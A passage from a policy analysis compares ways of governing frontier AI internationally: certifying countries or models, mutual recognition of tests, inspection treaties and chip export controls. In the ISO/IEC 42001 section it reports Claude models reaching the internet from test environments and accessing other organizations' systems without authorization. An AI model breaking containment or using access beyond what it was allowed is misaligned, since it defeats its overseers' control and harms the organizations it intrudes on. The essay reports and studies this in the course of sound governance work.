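It also leaves out the losses that the bans cause for the countries imposing them. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), which also uses an economic model, finds that sanctions do less to build a coalition when its members bear part of the losses. For AI these losses could be large, because a country's share of purchases may not reflect its importance as a supplier. If A made most of the best models, its exit would oblige the others to stop using them, and they might well refuse. Barrett (2008),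 in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, cautions that trade restrictions powerful enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy.

Excluded countries can retaliate too. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) considers how the United States might respond if Europe, Japan and South Korea pooled their efforts in AI, a much milder step than banning American products. Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. If A could do this to C, C would want more than 40% of the market on its side before joining.

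Finally, countries outside the agreement could form a rival bloc. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, while the United States leads Pax Silica, an AI supply chain initiative. *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes an undated draft State Department letter saying that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the letter will go out in that form. If A and B led separate blocs in the example, C would see 30% in one and 25% in the other, and neither bloc would grow. Real blocs might still attract members by offering investment or technology, but a certificate from one would then be worth less.

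### Warnings, partial restrictions and exclusion

Without partial certificates, a state would either have access to members' markets or lose it. The organizations that Trager and colleagues take as models allow intermediate measures. The FATF has a grey list as well as a black list. Ports can turn away or detain ships from countries that fall short of maritime standards, or subject them to costly inspections and delays. In 2015, after an airliner from Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in the Sinai desert, the United Kingdom stopped flights to and from that city's airport rather than all flights to Egypt.

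The IAIO could work similarly. Suppose Marovia, the invented state that IAIO monitors helped to get certified, later let an unlicensed company train a model. The IAIO would first publish a warning and agree an action plan with deadlines. If Marovia missed the deadlines, members might refuse its new frontier models and stop selling it new chips, while continuing to use its existing services. Marovia would lose its certificate, and all the trade that depended on it, only if it still failed to comply.

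Graduated penalties would be most useful against large members. If the IAIO could only certify or expel, it would probably overlook A's failures rather than set off the cascade. It could expel E without much risk, and smaller states would rightly resent the unequal treatment. But if A received a warning, it would remain a member and still have to apply its own bans, so C, D and E would see the same market shares as before and have no reason to leave.

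In the Future of Life Institute interview, Trager says one advantage of leaving enforcement to national governments is that it allows some flexibility. A government that thought a rule harmed its security could decline to enforce it against its own companies and accept the consequences in foreign markets. Few governments could realistically do this if the only consequence were total exclusion from those markets.

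*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* grades countries' rules on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in tiers from C up to S. Tier B requires only policies specific to agents, while tiers A and S also require regulatory action. The IAIO could attach different trade terms to grades like these, though each extra grade would create another boundary for governments to dispute.

Restrictions that depend on who the user is can be difficult to apply. According to Brookings, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. A restriction on a whole model or on new chips would be easier to administer.

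Graduated penalties also take time, and a state could spend a year on an action plan while its companies trained and released several dangerous models. The IAIO would need an emergency procedure that let members block a particular model without waiting for a decision about the country.

The strong version would also need a rule about who can withdraw a certificate, which the proposal does not specify. This matters less in the basic version, because each government decides how to respond to the IAIO's findings. In the strong version, a single decision to withdraw a certificate would oblige every member to restrict trade, so governments that wanted to avoid the restrictions would put pressure on whoever made that decision.

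The voting rules that Trager and colleagues suggest to reassure powerful states could make it almost impossible to decertify one. If the board decided by consensus, the accused state could block the decision alone. If votes followed market share and withdrawing certification needed a two-thirds majority, A could block it with E's support, since together they hold 40% of the market. Trager and colleagues point out that referring cases to the UN Security Council, as the nuclear inspectorate does, would be slow and highly political.

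The audit staff should probably be able to issue warnings and impose partial restrictions under published rules, with a board vote required only to withdraw certification fully. The state concerned should not take part in that vote. Powerful states might refuse to join on those terms, but if they could veto their own decertification, the threat of exclusion would apply only to other states.

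## The case for certifying models and companies instead

Disputes over who may decertify a powerful state would not arise if certificates covered only models and the companies that make them. Technical bodies would test the models and audit the companies, and governments would accept each other's results.

Certifying models and companies deals directly with the sources of harm. A buyer who knows that a country has good laws still doesn't know whether a particular model would help someone make a nerve agent. Testing that model could answer the question, or at least reduce the uncertainty.

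Certifying models and companies is also fairer to careful companies. When Marovia, the invented state from the earlier examples, failed its first audit, its developer risked losing foreign customers no matter how careful it was. The developer could have kept them if it had its own certificate.

Certifying models and companies does not require a new international organization. Testing firms, accreditation bodies and international standards already exist, so two governments could begin by accepting each other's tests for a single risk. A failed test would block one model without closing any market to a whole country, so governments would have less reason to overlook failures.

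Companies would benefit too. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that do not know which of many overlapping rules to follow, or whom to hire to check their compliance. It recommends that countries deliberately make their rules overlap, partly to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient regulator. Although Google's charitable arm paid for the research and Google would gain from fewer duplicate checks, the confusion the paper describes is plausible.

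### From a written standard to a certificate accepted abroad

A certificate that works in several countries depends on a chain of separate decisions. A standards body sets requirements for a model or company, for example that a model must not give a novice usable instructions for a chemical weapon. A laboratory designs a test for each requirement, deciding how many requests to try, what tools to give the model and how hard to try to break its safeguards. A certification body reviews the results and issues a certificate for a named version and a limited period. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory and the certifier are competent and impartial. Finally, governments agree to accept certificates from each other's accredited bodies.

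Later steps cannot correct mistakes in earlier ones. Accreditation can show that a laboratory ran a test properly, but not that the test measures the right thing.

The best-known example in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organization controls its AI work. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an accredited American audit firm, had certified the company under the standard.

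That certificate covers Anthropic's management system. The auditor checks whether the company assesses risks and acts on what it learns, but does not test what its models can do or find that they are safe. Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) notes that Anthropic has since reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. A company can have orderly procedures and still misjudge its product, so buyers also need a test of the model.

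### One test for two markets

Suppose the Marovian developer wants to sell a model in Estia and Corland, two invented countries with capable regulators. Each country requires tests for dangerous biological, cyber and deceptive capabilities, which take six weeks and cost $2 million. Without mutual recognition, the developer would test the model in one country and then the other, taking twelve weeks and spending $4 million.

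Estia and Corland agree on a common standard and accept each other's certificates. The developer takes the model to an accredited Estian laboratory, which passes it. The certificate lists the tests, the safeguards and an expiry date, and includes a digital fingerprint of the model's weights so that nobody can substitute another version. Corland's regulator checks the fingerprint and the laboratory's accreditation. The Estian testers did not try harmful requests in Corlandic, so the regulator adds its own test, which takes a week and costs $100,000. The developer enters both markets after seven weeks, having spent $2.1 million.

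Two months later, Corland's police find that criminals have bypassed the model's cyber safeguards. Corland suspends the model at home and alerts Estia, whose laboratory repeats its test. If the laboratory was careless the first time, the accreditation body can suspend it, and both countries must then re-examine the other models it passed.

To save this money, Corland gives up most of its own independent check. If each laboratory misses one dangerous model in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, two full tests would let through one dangerous model in a hundred, while the shared test lets through one in ten. The real difference would be smaller, since laboratories using the same methods tend to make the same mistakes. The two governments could spend some of the savings on repeating a random selection of each other's tests.

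### What European law provides

The EU AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers assess most of these systems themselves. Independent assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

Article 39 of the Act extends this to countries outside the EU. An assessment body there may do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements. The EU's older mutual recognition agreements cover listed sectors, such as machinery, so governments would have to add AI to them or negotiate new ones before Article 39 had much effect. Foreign bodies also have little to certify yet, because in 2026 the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, in most cases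 until December 2027.

Even a full set of agreements would not cover frontier models themselves, because the European Commission supervises general-purpose models directly. An American laboratory therefore could not use Article 39 to certify a frontier model for the whole European market. Article 39 is a useful legal template for lawmakers, but it is not evidence that mutual recognition works for frontier AI.

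### American proposals for private and public checkers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the US government authorize private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused their models. The government could authorize several bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. It could also adjust or drop approaches that failed.

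Competition might produce better tests, but it could also reward leniency, so Ball includes safeguards against that. The main limitation abroad is that an American statute cannot protect a company from lawsuits in foreign courts. Other countries would have to offer their own incentive, most obviously market access.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is an industry-funded self-regulatory organization that oversees stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary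 at first and later required for release in the United States. The White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with the Treasury Secretary's involvement.

The same article warns that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would hesitate to let an American body funded by industry set international standards. The body's findings could also be national security secrets, so foreign regulators might have to accept a certificate without seeing the evidence for it.

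In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) doubts that any federal regulator could be independent, because a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 left almost every agency answerable to the president. He prefers an independent board that would set standards for outside auditors to apply, as in accounting. The accounting profession set up an international committee in 1973, but the SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 it became a board independent of the industry that paid for it, with full-time members who gave up their positions at firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

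This is an encouraging precedent for private standards that cross borders without a treaty. But it took 28 years to create the independent board, and an influential regulator had to insist on it. The United States still uses its own accounting standards.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, addresses mutual recognition most directly. Responding to the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, he calls for a security review agency created by statute, with emergency powers, protection against capture by industry or politicians, and a path to mutual recognition with allies. Allies could examine such an agency's procedures before relying on its decisions. The voluntary framework that the government and leading companies discussed in August was still secret when Nolan (2026) described it in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*,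 and foreign regulators can hardly accept a test based on rules they cannot read.

The White House instead chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Under its four layers, companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check their controls, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the agreement. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) nevertheless welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation.

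*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore hire the auditors before they have to settle what should be audited, and no date is set for the auditors to finish.

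Desai (2026) correctly notes in *Schellman CEO* that the Joint Commitment also does not define the qualifications or independence an auditor needs, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm, which certified Anthropic, sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

Legislators and companies disagree about how to fill it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require independent audits, with duties that vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) compares it with a draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. The FRONTIER Act would set licensing requirements for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let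 them certify themselves and would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price".

Anthropic's side has some merit. Few people can test frontier models well, so strict licensing might leave too few evaluators, and a hostile administration could use licences to punish a company it disliked. But self-certification is a poor basis for mutual recognition because it leaves evaluators unaccredited. A regulator in Tokyo would have to investigate each American evaluator itself, so accepting the evaluator's results would save little over repeating the test.

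### Conflicts of interest, updates and unwilling states

An auditor that depends on a developer for income may lose a customer by reporting bad news. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares such auditors to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rule seems too weak, since a disappointed developer could hire someone else next time. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers. The Council on Foreign Relations article also calls for funding from outside the industry for writing the standards, with companies paying only for shared testing tools.

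Tests also go out of date. New models become too capable for old benchmarks to measure well, and users discover ways round safeguards that no tester had tried. Short-lived certificates can allow for this. Desai describes a new American scheme that retests AI agents every quarter. In the invented example, quarterly tests would cost the developer $8 million a year. A large company could easily afford this, but it might put a small one out of business. Cheaper tests for less capable models would help.

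The model itself may change even faster. Ball writes that developers already update their models' weights almost weekly, so a model could change about six times during a six-week test. He would therefore certify the company, including its internal models, research practices and safety procedures. The EU AI Act takes another approach for high-risk systems. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but lets a system that keeps learning change in ways its provider planned and documented beforehand. A certificate for a frontier model could similarly allow small updates and require a new test when capabilities rise by more than an agreed amount.

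Neither solution works well for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards, often with little computing power. Ball acknowledges this problem but does not resolve it. The laboratory could at least test such a model with its safeguards removed, and certify it only if that version is safe enough to release.

The objection that product certificates don't constrain states that ignore them is harder to answer. A developer needs a certificate only if it wants to sell where one is compulsory. Its government could let it build a dangerous model for use at home, or for sale to other countries that don't require certificates, and no outside auditor would have a right to enter.

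Supporters can reply that an import ban on a whole country would not stop this either. They could also adapt the other half of the IAIO's enforcement by allowing advanced chips to be sold only to certified companies. Certifying companies can make up for a state's lack of skilled staff. But a government determined to evade the rules could still order a certified company to hand over its chips or its model, and a private auditor could not stop it.

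### Combining the two kinds of certificate

Mutual recognition already involves judging governments to some extent. Corland could accept the Estian certificate without examining Marovia, but it had to trust Estia to supervise its laboratories. If twenty countries wanted to recognize one another's certificates, each would have to assess the other nineteen, for a total of 380 assessments. The IAIO could instead assess each country once, for a total of twenty. It would check whether each state accredits laboratories honestly, can compel developers to submit their models and can take a dangerous model off the market, while the laboratories would still test the models.

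A careful developer in an uncertified state could apply for a certificate from a laboratory in a certified one. To give the certificate some legal force, members might require the developer to run the model from a data centre in a certified state, where a regulator could shut it down. Trager and colleagues' import rule would need an exception for such models.

However, the exception would weaken one of the main pressures on governments to improve, because a company with its own certificate would have much less reason to lobby for better rules at home. Limiting the exception to, say, three years would protect the company while its government built a regulator, and would still give the company a reason to lobby. The exception should probably not cover large shipments of advanced chips, because a government could seize them once they arrived.

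A group of allies could start with Rasser's kind of mutual recognition, limited to a few tests, and later require each partner's regulator to pass a common audit. This would show them which tests are reliable before making a whole country's trade depend on them.

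## The case for a treaty with international inspection

A government determined to build a dangerous model could do so without a certificate. It would lose foreign customers and eventually foreign chips, but it could keep training with the chips it already has. Treaty advocates argue that if one uncontrolled AI system could cause a global catastrophe, every state capable of building one has to refrain, and that a loss of trade is too weak a penalty and comes too late.

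Timing is a weakness of certification. Graduated penalties could easily take a year, while the developer in Marovia, the invented state from earlier examples, needed about nine days for its training run.

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task until someone knows how to keep it under control. They note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese competitor would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, some other developer would probably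 catch up within a couple of years.

If the harm from AI is mostly fraud and cybercrime, rules that cover 90% of the industry prevent most of it, and certification looks worthwhile. But if a single system could disable humanity, the uncovered 10% could still cause a catastrophe. Partial coverage would reduce that risk, since one reckless country is less dangerous than ten, but few people would be content with it.

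### Why rivals might accept inspectors

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The simple game below shows when that is true. Its payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better for the state making the choice.

| Choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
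|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each state likes mutual restraint best but fears being the only one to hold back. If it thinks there is an even chance that its rival will hold back, racing is worth 2.5 on average and restraint only 2. Restraint becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds two-thirds. Inspectors could lead both states to choose restraint by giving each good evidence about the other. This is why Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

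The result changes if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Each state then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so information isn't enough and a treaty would also need penalties. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 2 points to make restraint worthwhile.

The case for a treaty depends mainly on what governments think the winner of a race would get. A government has little reason to want to be first if it expects to lose control of its own system, but a strong reason if it expects lasting military superiority. In the second case, the treaty must include a penalty that the government would consider worse than inspection.

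### An agency to inspect data centres

The usual model is the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate founded in 1957. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes its two roles, which are promoting peaceful nuclear energy and inspecting facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. According to Uppsala University (2026), the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

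*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency with the same double role. States would agree to let developers train frontier models only under common safeguards, such as risk assessments, independent tests and protection against theft. The safeguards would apply to any training run above a compute threshold, which Belfield put at around 10²⁶ FLOP. This agency would monitor companies and data centres directly, whereas the IAIO would certify a state's regulator, though Belfield regards the difference as one of degree.

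He would build the agency in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, evaluate the newest frontier systems.
2. The institutes share data and methods through an international network.
3. Governments turn the best methods into common safeguards at regular AI summits.
4. The agency compares companies' published policies with the rules and with independent findings, and tries out remote monitoring.
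5. Its auditors visit the largest data centres, perhaps checking randomly chosen racks of chips for tampering.

Critics object that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield replies that training is very tangible. He estimates that by 2030 the largest run could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. A run that large would be hard for inspectors to miss. But this answers the objection only for training, because someone could still carry a finished model out of the building on a few storage drives.

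Belfield leaves the response to a breach mostly to national regulators, who could halt the training run and penalize the company. If the state itself committed the breach, an agency closely modeled on the IAEA would refer the case to the UN Security Council. Belfield prefers to cut off the state's supply of chips and proposes a second agreement to do so.

### A non-proliferation bargain for chips

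Most states have given up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets them trade in civilian nuclear technology. Article III forbids members to sell nuclear material or processing equipment to states without these safeguards. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply the same rule to advanced AI chips. Members could not export large quantities of them to any state the AI agency had not found compliant. If a state broke the safeguards, members would stop selling it chips until it complied again.

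The agreement would grow out of existing export controls in four phases. The first would set up a chip registry like the one proposed for the IAIO, using reports from as few as six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). The second would make each holder responsible for missing chips and introduce random audits. In the third, manufacturers would build security features into the chips, which might include ways to check a chip's location or switch it off remotely. Members would not withhold chips from states outside the agency's safeguards until the fourth phase.

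Belfield mainly argues that very few firms make these chips. The nuclear goods that suppliers already control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. The agreement could work with only five active members: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also lose value quickly, so a state that stockpiled them would soon fall behind.

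The same concentration creates a large gap in enforcement. Losing access to chips would be a serious threat to the United Arab Emirates but hardly to the United States, whose companies design most of them. Belfield acknowledges that importing countries might resent this hierarchy, as many do under the NPT. He also expects the AI agency to consist of American allies and exclude China. Without China, the agency would do little about the rivalry that most worries supporters of a treaty, although Belfield points out that it would offer China a way to regain access to chips.

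### A treaty that halts frontier training

Scher and colleagues would put both rivals under the same limits. Their proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Trager and colleagues used the same upper figure as an example of where licensing might begin. That threshold is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would have covered it.

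Members would have to find existing chips, track new ones and bring almost all of them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside these facilities. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and almost two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit would make a secret frontier run very slow, but a patient developer could still carry out a medium-sized one.

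In Marovia, inspectors would have refused permission for the planned run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, however careful the developer was. The 600 undeclared chips in the annex would have been a breach regardless of how the operator was using them.

Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and the United States and China would also use their own intelligence services. An executive council, initially made up of these two countries, would govern the agreement. Members would first respond to a breach with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, they could take stronger steps to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare these steps to past interventions against states that broke arms control agreements, so they presumably include sabotage or force.

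The agreement also restricts research, which is probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which would not need approval, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. Members would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

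They acknowledge that the world would lose useful AI, perhaps for decades, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments could abuse their new powers to watch researchers. But they argue that an uncontrolled race could leave a handful of people in charge of superintelligence, which would be a greater danger to democracy. That is plausible if superintelligence is near, but if it is far off or impossible, the treaty would have these drawbacks and very little benefit.

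Existential Risk Observatory, which sponsors the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, explains in *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out* that members would pause only when AI safety institutes judged the risk, including the risk of losing control, unacceptable. This treaty would probably be easier to sign, but it relies on the institutes to recognize the danger in time. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can yet predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, and that once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training.

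### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have already negotiated one binding AI treaty, though for a different purpose. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can also join. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and binds only the states that ratify it.

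Parties to the convention must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess and reduce risks, tell people where appropriate that they are dealing with an AI system, and provide remedies for serious harm to people's rights. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's rules or take other suitable measures. National defence falls outside the convention, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

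Each party to the convention appoints its own independent oversight body and reports periodically to a conference of all the parties. The convention has no international inspectors, certificates or trade penalties, because its negotiators wanted shared legal principles that countries with very different laws could adopt. A party could comply fully without licensing a training run. The convention shows that states will accept binding duties on AI, but these duties are much lighter than a ban on training or a right for foreigners to enter data centres.

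### Treaties and certificates compared

| | Country certification | Inspection agency with chip agreement | Halt treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must start | A few large markets | Chip-making states | The United States and China |
| Military AI | Excluded | Covered only if members agree | Covered, because the limits apply to all training |
| What outsiders examine | Laws and regulators | Companies and large data centres | Chips, training runs and researchers |
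| Penalty | Lost trade | Lost chip supplies | Sanctions, then disruption |
| Main threat to its survival | A large market leaves | Other countries make their own chips | Training becomes much cheaper |

Trager and colleagues doubt that arms control can move fast enough, and the history of nuclear inspections supports them. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency began work. Just Security describes a call by over 300 experts and 90 organizations for governments to move much faster and agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. A list of red lines is far easier to draw up than an inspection system, but it would do little to reassure a suspicious rival.

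Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, so they propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. They add that delay makes inspection harder, because chips spread and governments may build secret facilities. Belfield's phases follow a similar logic. Staging is a sensible response to the lack of political will, but it gives up much of the treaty's advantage over certification, since the early stages would be no more binding than a certificate.

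Arms control can move quickly when rivals want it to. According to Uppsala University, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American inspectors watch every truck leaving a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah, while the two governments were still adversaries. But inspectors could count missiles at a gate without learning much about how to build them. Checking an AI training run may reveal more, and the available methods, three of which *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses, are not equally mature.

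Trager and colleagues' second objection concerns the Security Council, where the United States and China can both veto action. The halt treaty avoids the Council, but its own executive council would begin with the same two countries and could hardly discipline either of them. In practice, each would probably rely on its own intelligence and threats, much as in most earlier arms control between two states. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 31 agreements and finds that in bilateral agreements the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. Neutral inspectors are more common in agreements with many members.

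A wider treaty could give other countries more influence. In *Article III*, a draft on the companion website to the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a conference of all parties elects the executive council. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law site, argues that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization should become a treaty body that sets safety standards and monitors compliance. These designs would be more legitimate, but they would also let more governments delay decisions.

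Trager and colleagues also observe that IAEA inspections under the NPT verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. The leading powers are largely exempt, but in AI they most need inspecting. This is a good argument against copying the NPT but not against the halt treaty, which would inspect the United States and China first. The need to inspect those two countries also explains why the treaty would be so hard to sign.

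Treaties are not necessarily more durable than certificates. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. But a formal withdrawal at least warns other members, who might otherwise not learn of a rival's plans until its new AI model appeared.

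### A treaty that creates the certifying body

States can pursue both approaches. Trager and colleagues call an "IAEA for AI" a desirable goal but say that civilian rules should not have to wait for it. Two of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Jaime Villalobos, are also among Shih's co-authors on verification between the United States and China.

A treaty could establish the IAIO and oblige its members to restrict trade with uncertified states. Belfield's plan comes close to this, because a state could buy advanced chips only if the agency had certified its system of regulation. The disadvantage is that a treaty must be ratified, which in the United States requires two-thirds of the Senate, whereas ordinary legislation could create the trade restrictions.

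It would probably be quicker to set up certification first and then add a treaty for what certification can't cover. The IAIO would audit civilian regulators, while the treaty, agreed separately between the leading powers, would limit the largest training runs, including military ones, and let inspectors check them. Both could use the same chip registry. The treaty's inspectors would have a right to examine undeclared chips even if the government called them a military secret.

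Trade pressure might help bring about that agreement. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. But the threat only works if Washington would lift the restrictions in return for a treaty. If Chinese leaders expected to face them anyway, they would do better to invest in their own chip industry.

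## The case for export controls among allied states

Advocates of export controls want the few states that supply advanced chips and models to act immediately, without waiting for a rival to sign a treaty or pass an audit.

Export controls among allied states need far fewer participants than a treaty or a certification scheme. Belfield's chip agreement, for example, needs only five active members. The legal powers also exist. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department can impose a new licence requirement within days.

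Chips are scarce, physical and quickly outdated, so a state that cannot buy them falls behind. Withholding them slows both military and civilian projects, so allied states don't have to define where civilian AI ends. They also don't need to send inspectors into the rival's territory. These are large advantages over certification if the main danger is a hostile government with powerful AI.

### How a control works

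The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter has to check whether the item is on the control list, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If these facts trigger a control, the exporter applies for a licence, and the State, Defense and Energy departments help review the application. Officials normally refuse applications that fall under a "presumption of denial", and weigh those under "case-by-case review" on their merits.

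Suppose an American supplier wants to sell 2,000 advanced chips to a data centre in Marovia, the invented state used earlier. The chips are powerful enough to be on the list, but Marovia is not a restricted destination. The supplier still needs a licence if the data centre's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) dates this parent-company rule to November 2023.

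The international export control groups that Trager and colleagues take as models keep common lists of controlled items, while each member issues licences under its own law. Under the groups' "no undercut" rule, if Japan refuses a sale and tells the other members, they refuse essentially the same sale, or at least consult Japan before approving it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, has a weaker rule. Its members report some sales that another member has refused, but they remain free to make them. Adding an item to its list also requires consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block additions. This helps explain why the United States, Japan and the Netherlands coordinated their chipmaking controls outside it.

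### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips and some chipmaking equipment to China. A year later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security closed loopholes and extended the controls to more chips and countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023).

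The policy towards China has since changed direction several times. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 it agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* interprets this as a "moving gap" doctrine, under which Washington tries to keep its lead at the frontier but no longer tries to stop competitors from advancing.

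The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law in January, moving the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters must certify that supply in the United States is sufficient, have a third party test the chips there, and check who the customers are and who will use the chips remotely.

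AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports to China had been "minimal". The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, when Beijing was also licensing imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. That is a generous allowance for a policy of denial, because at the speed assumed in earlier examples, 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about twelve days.

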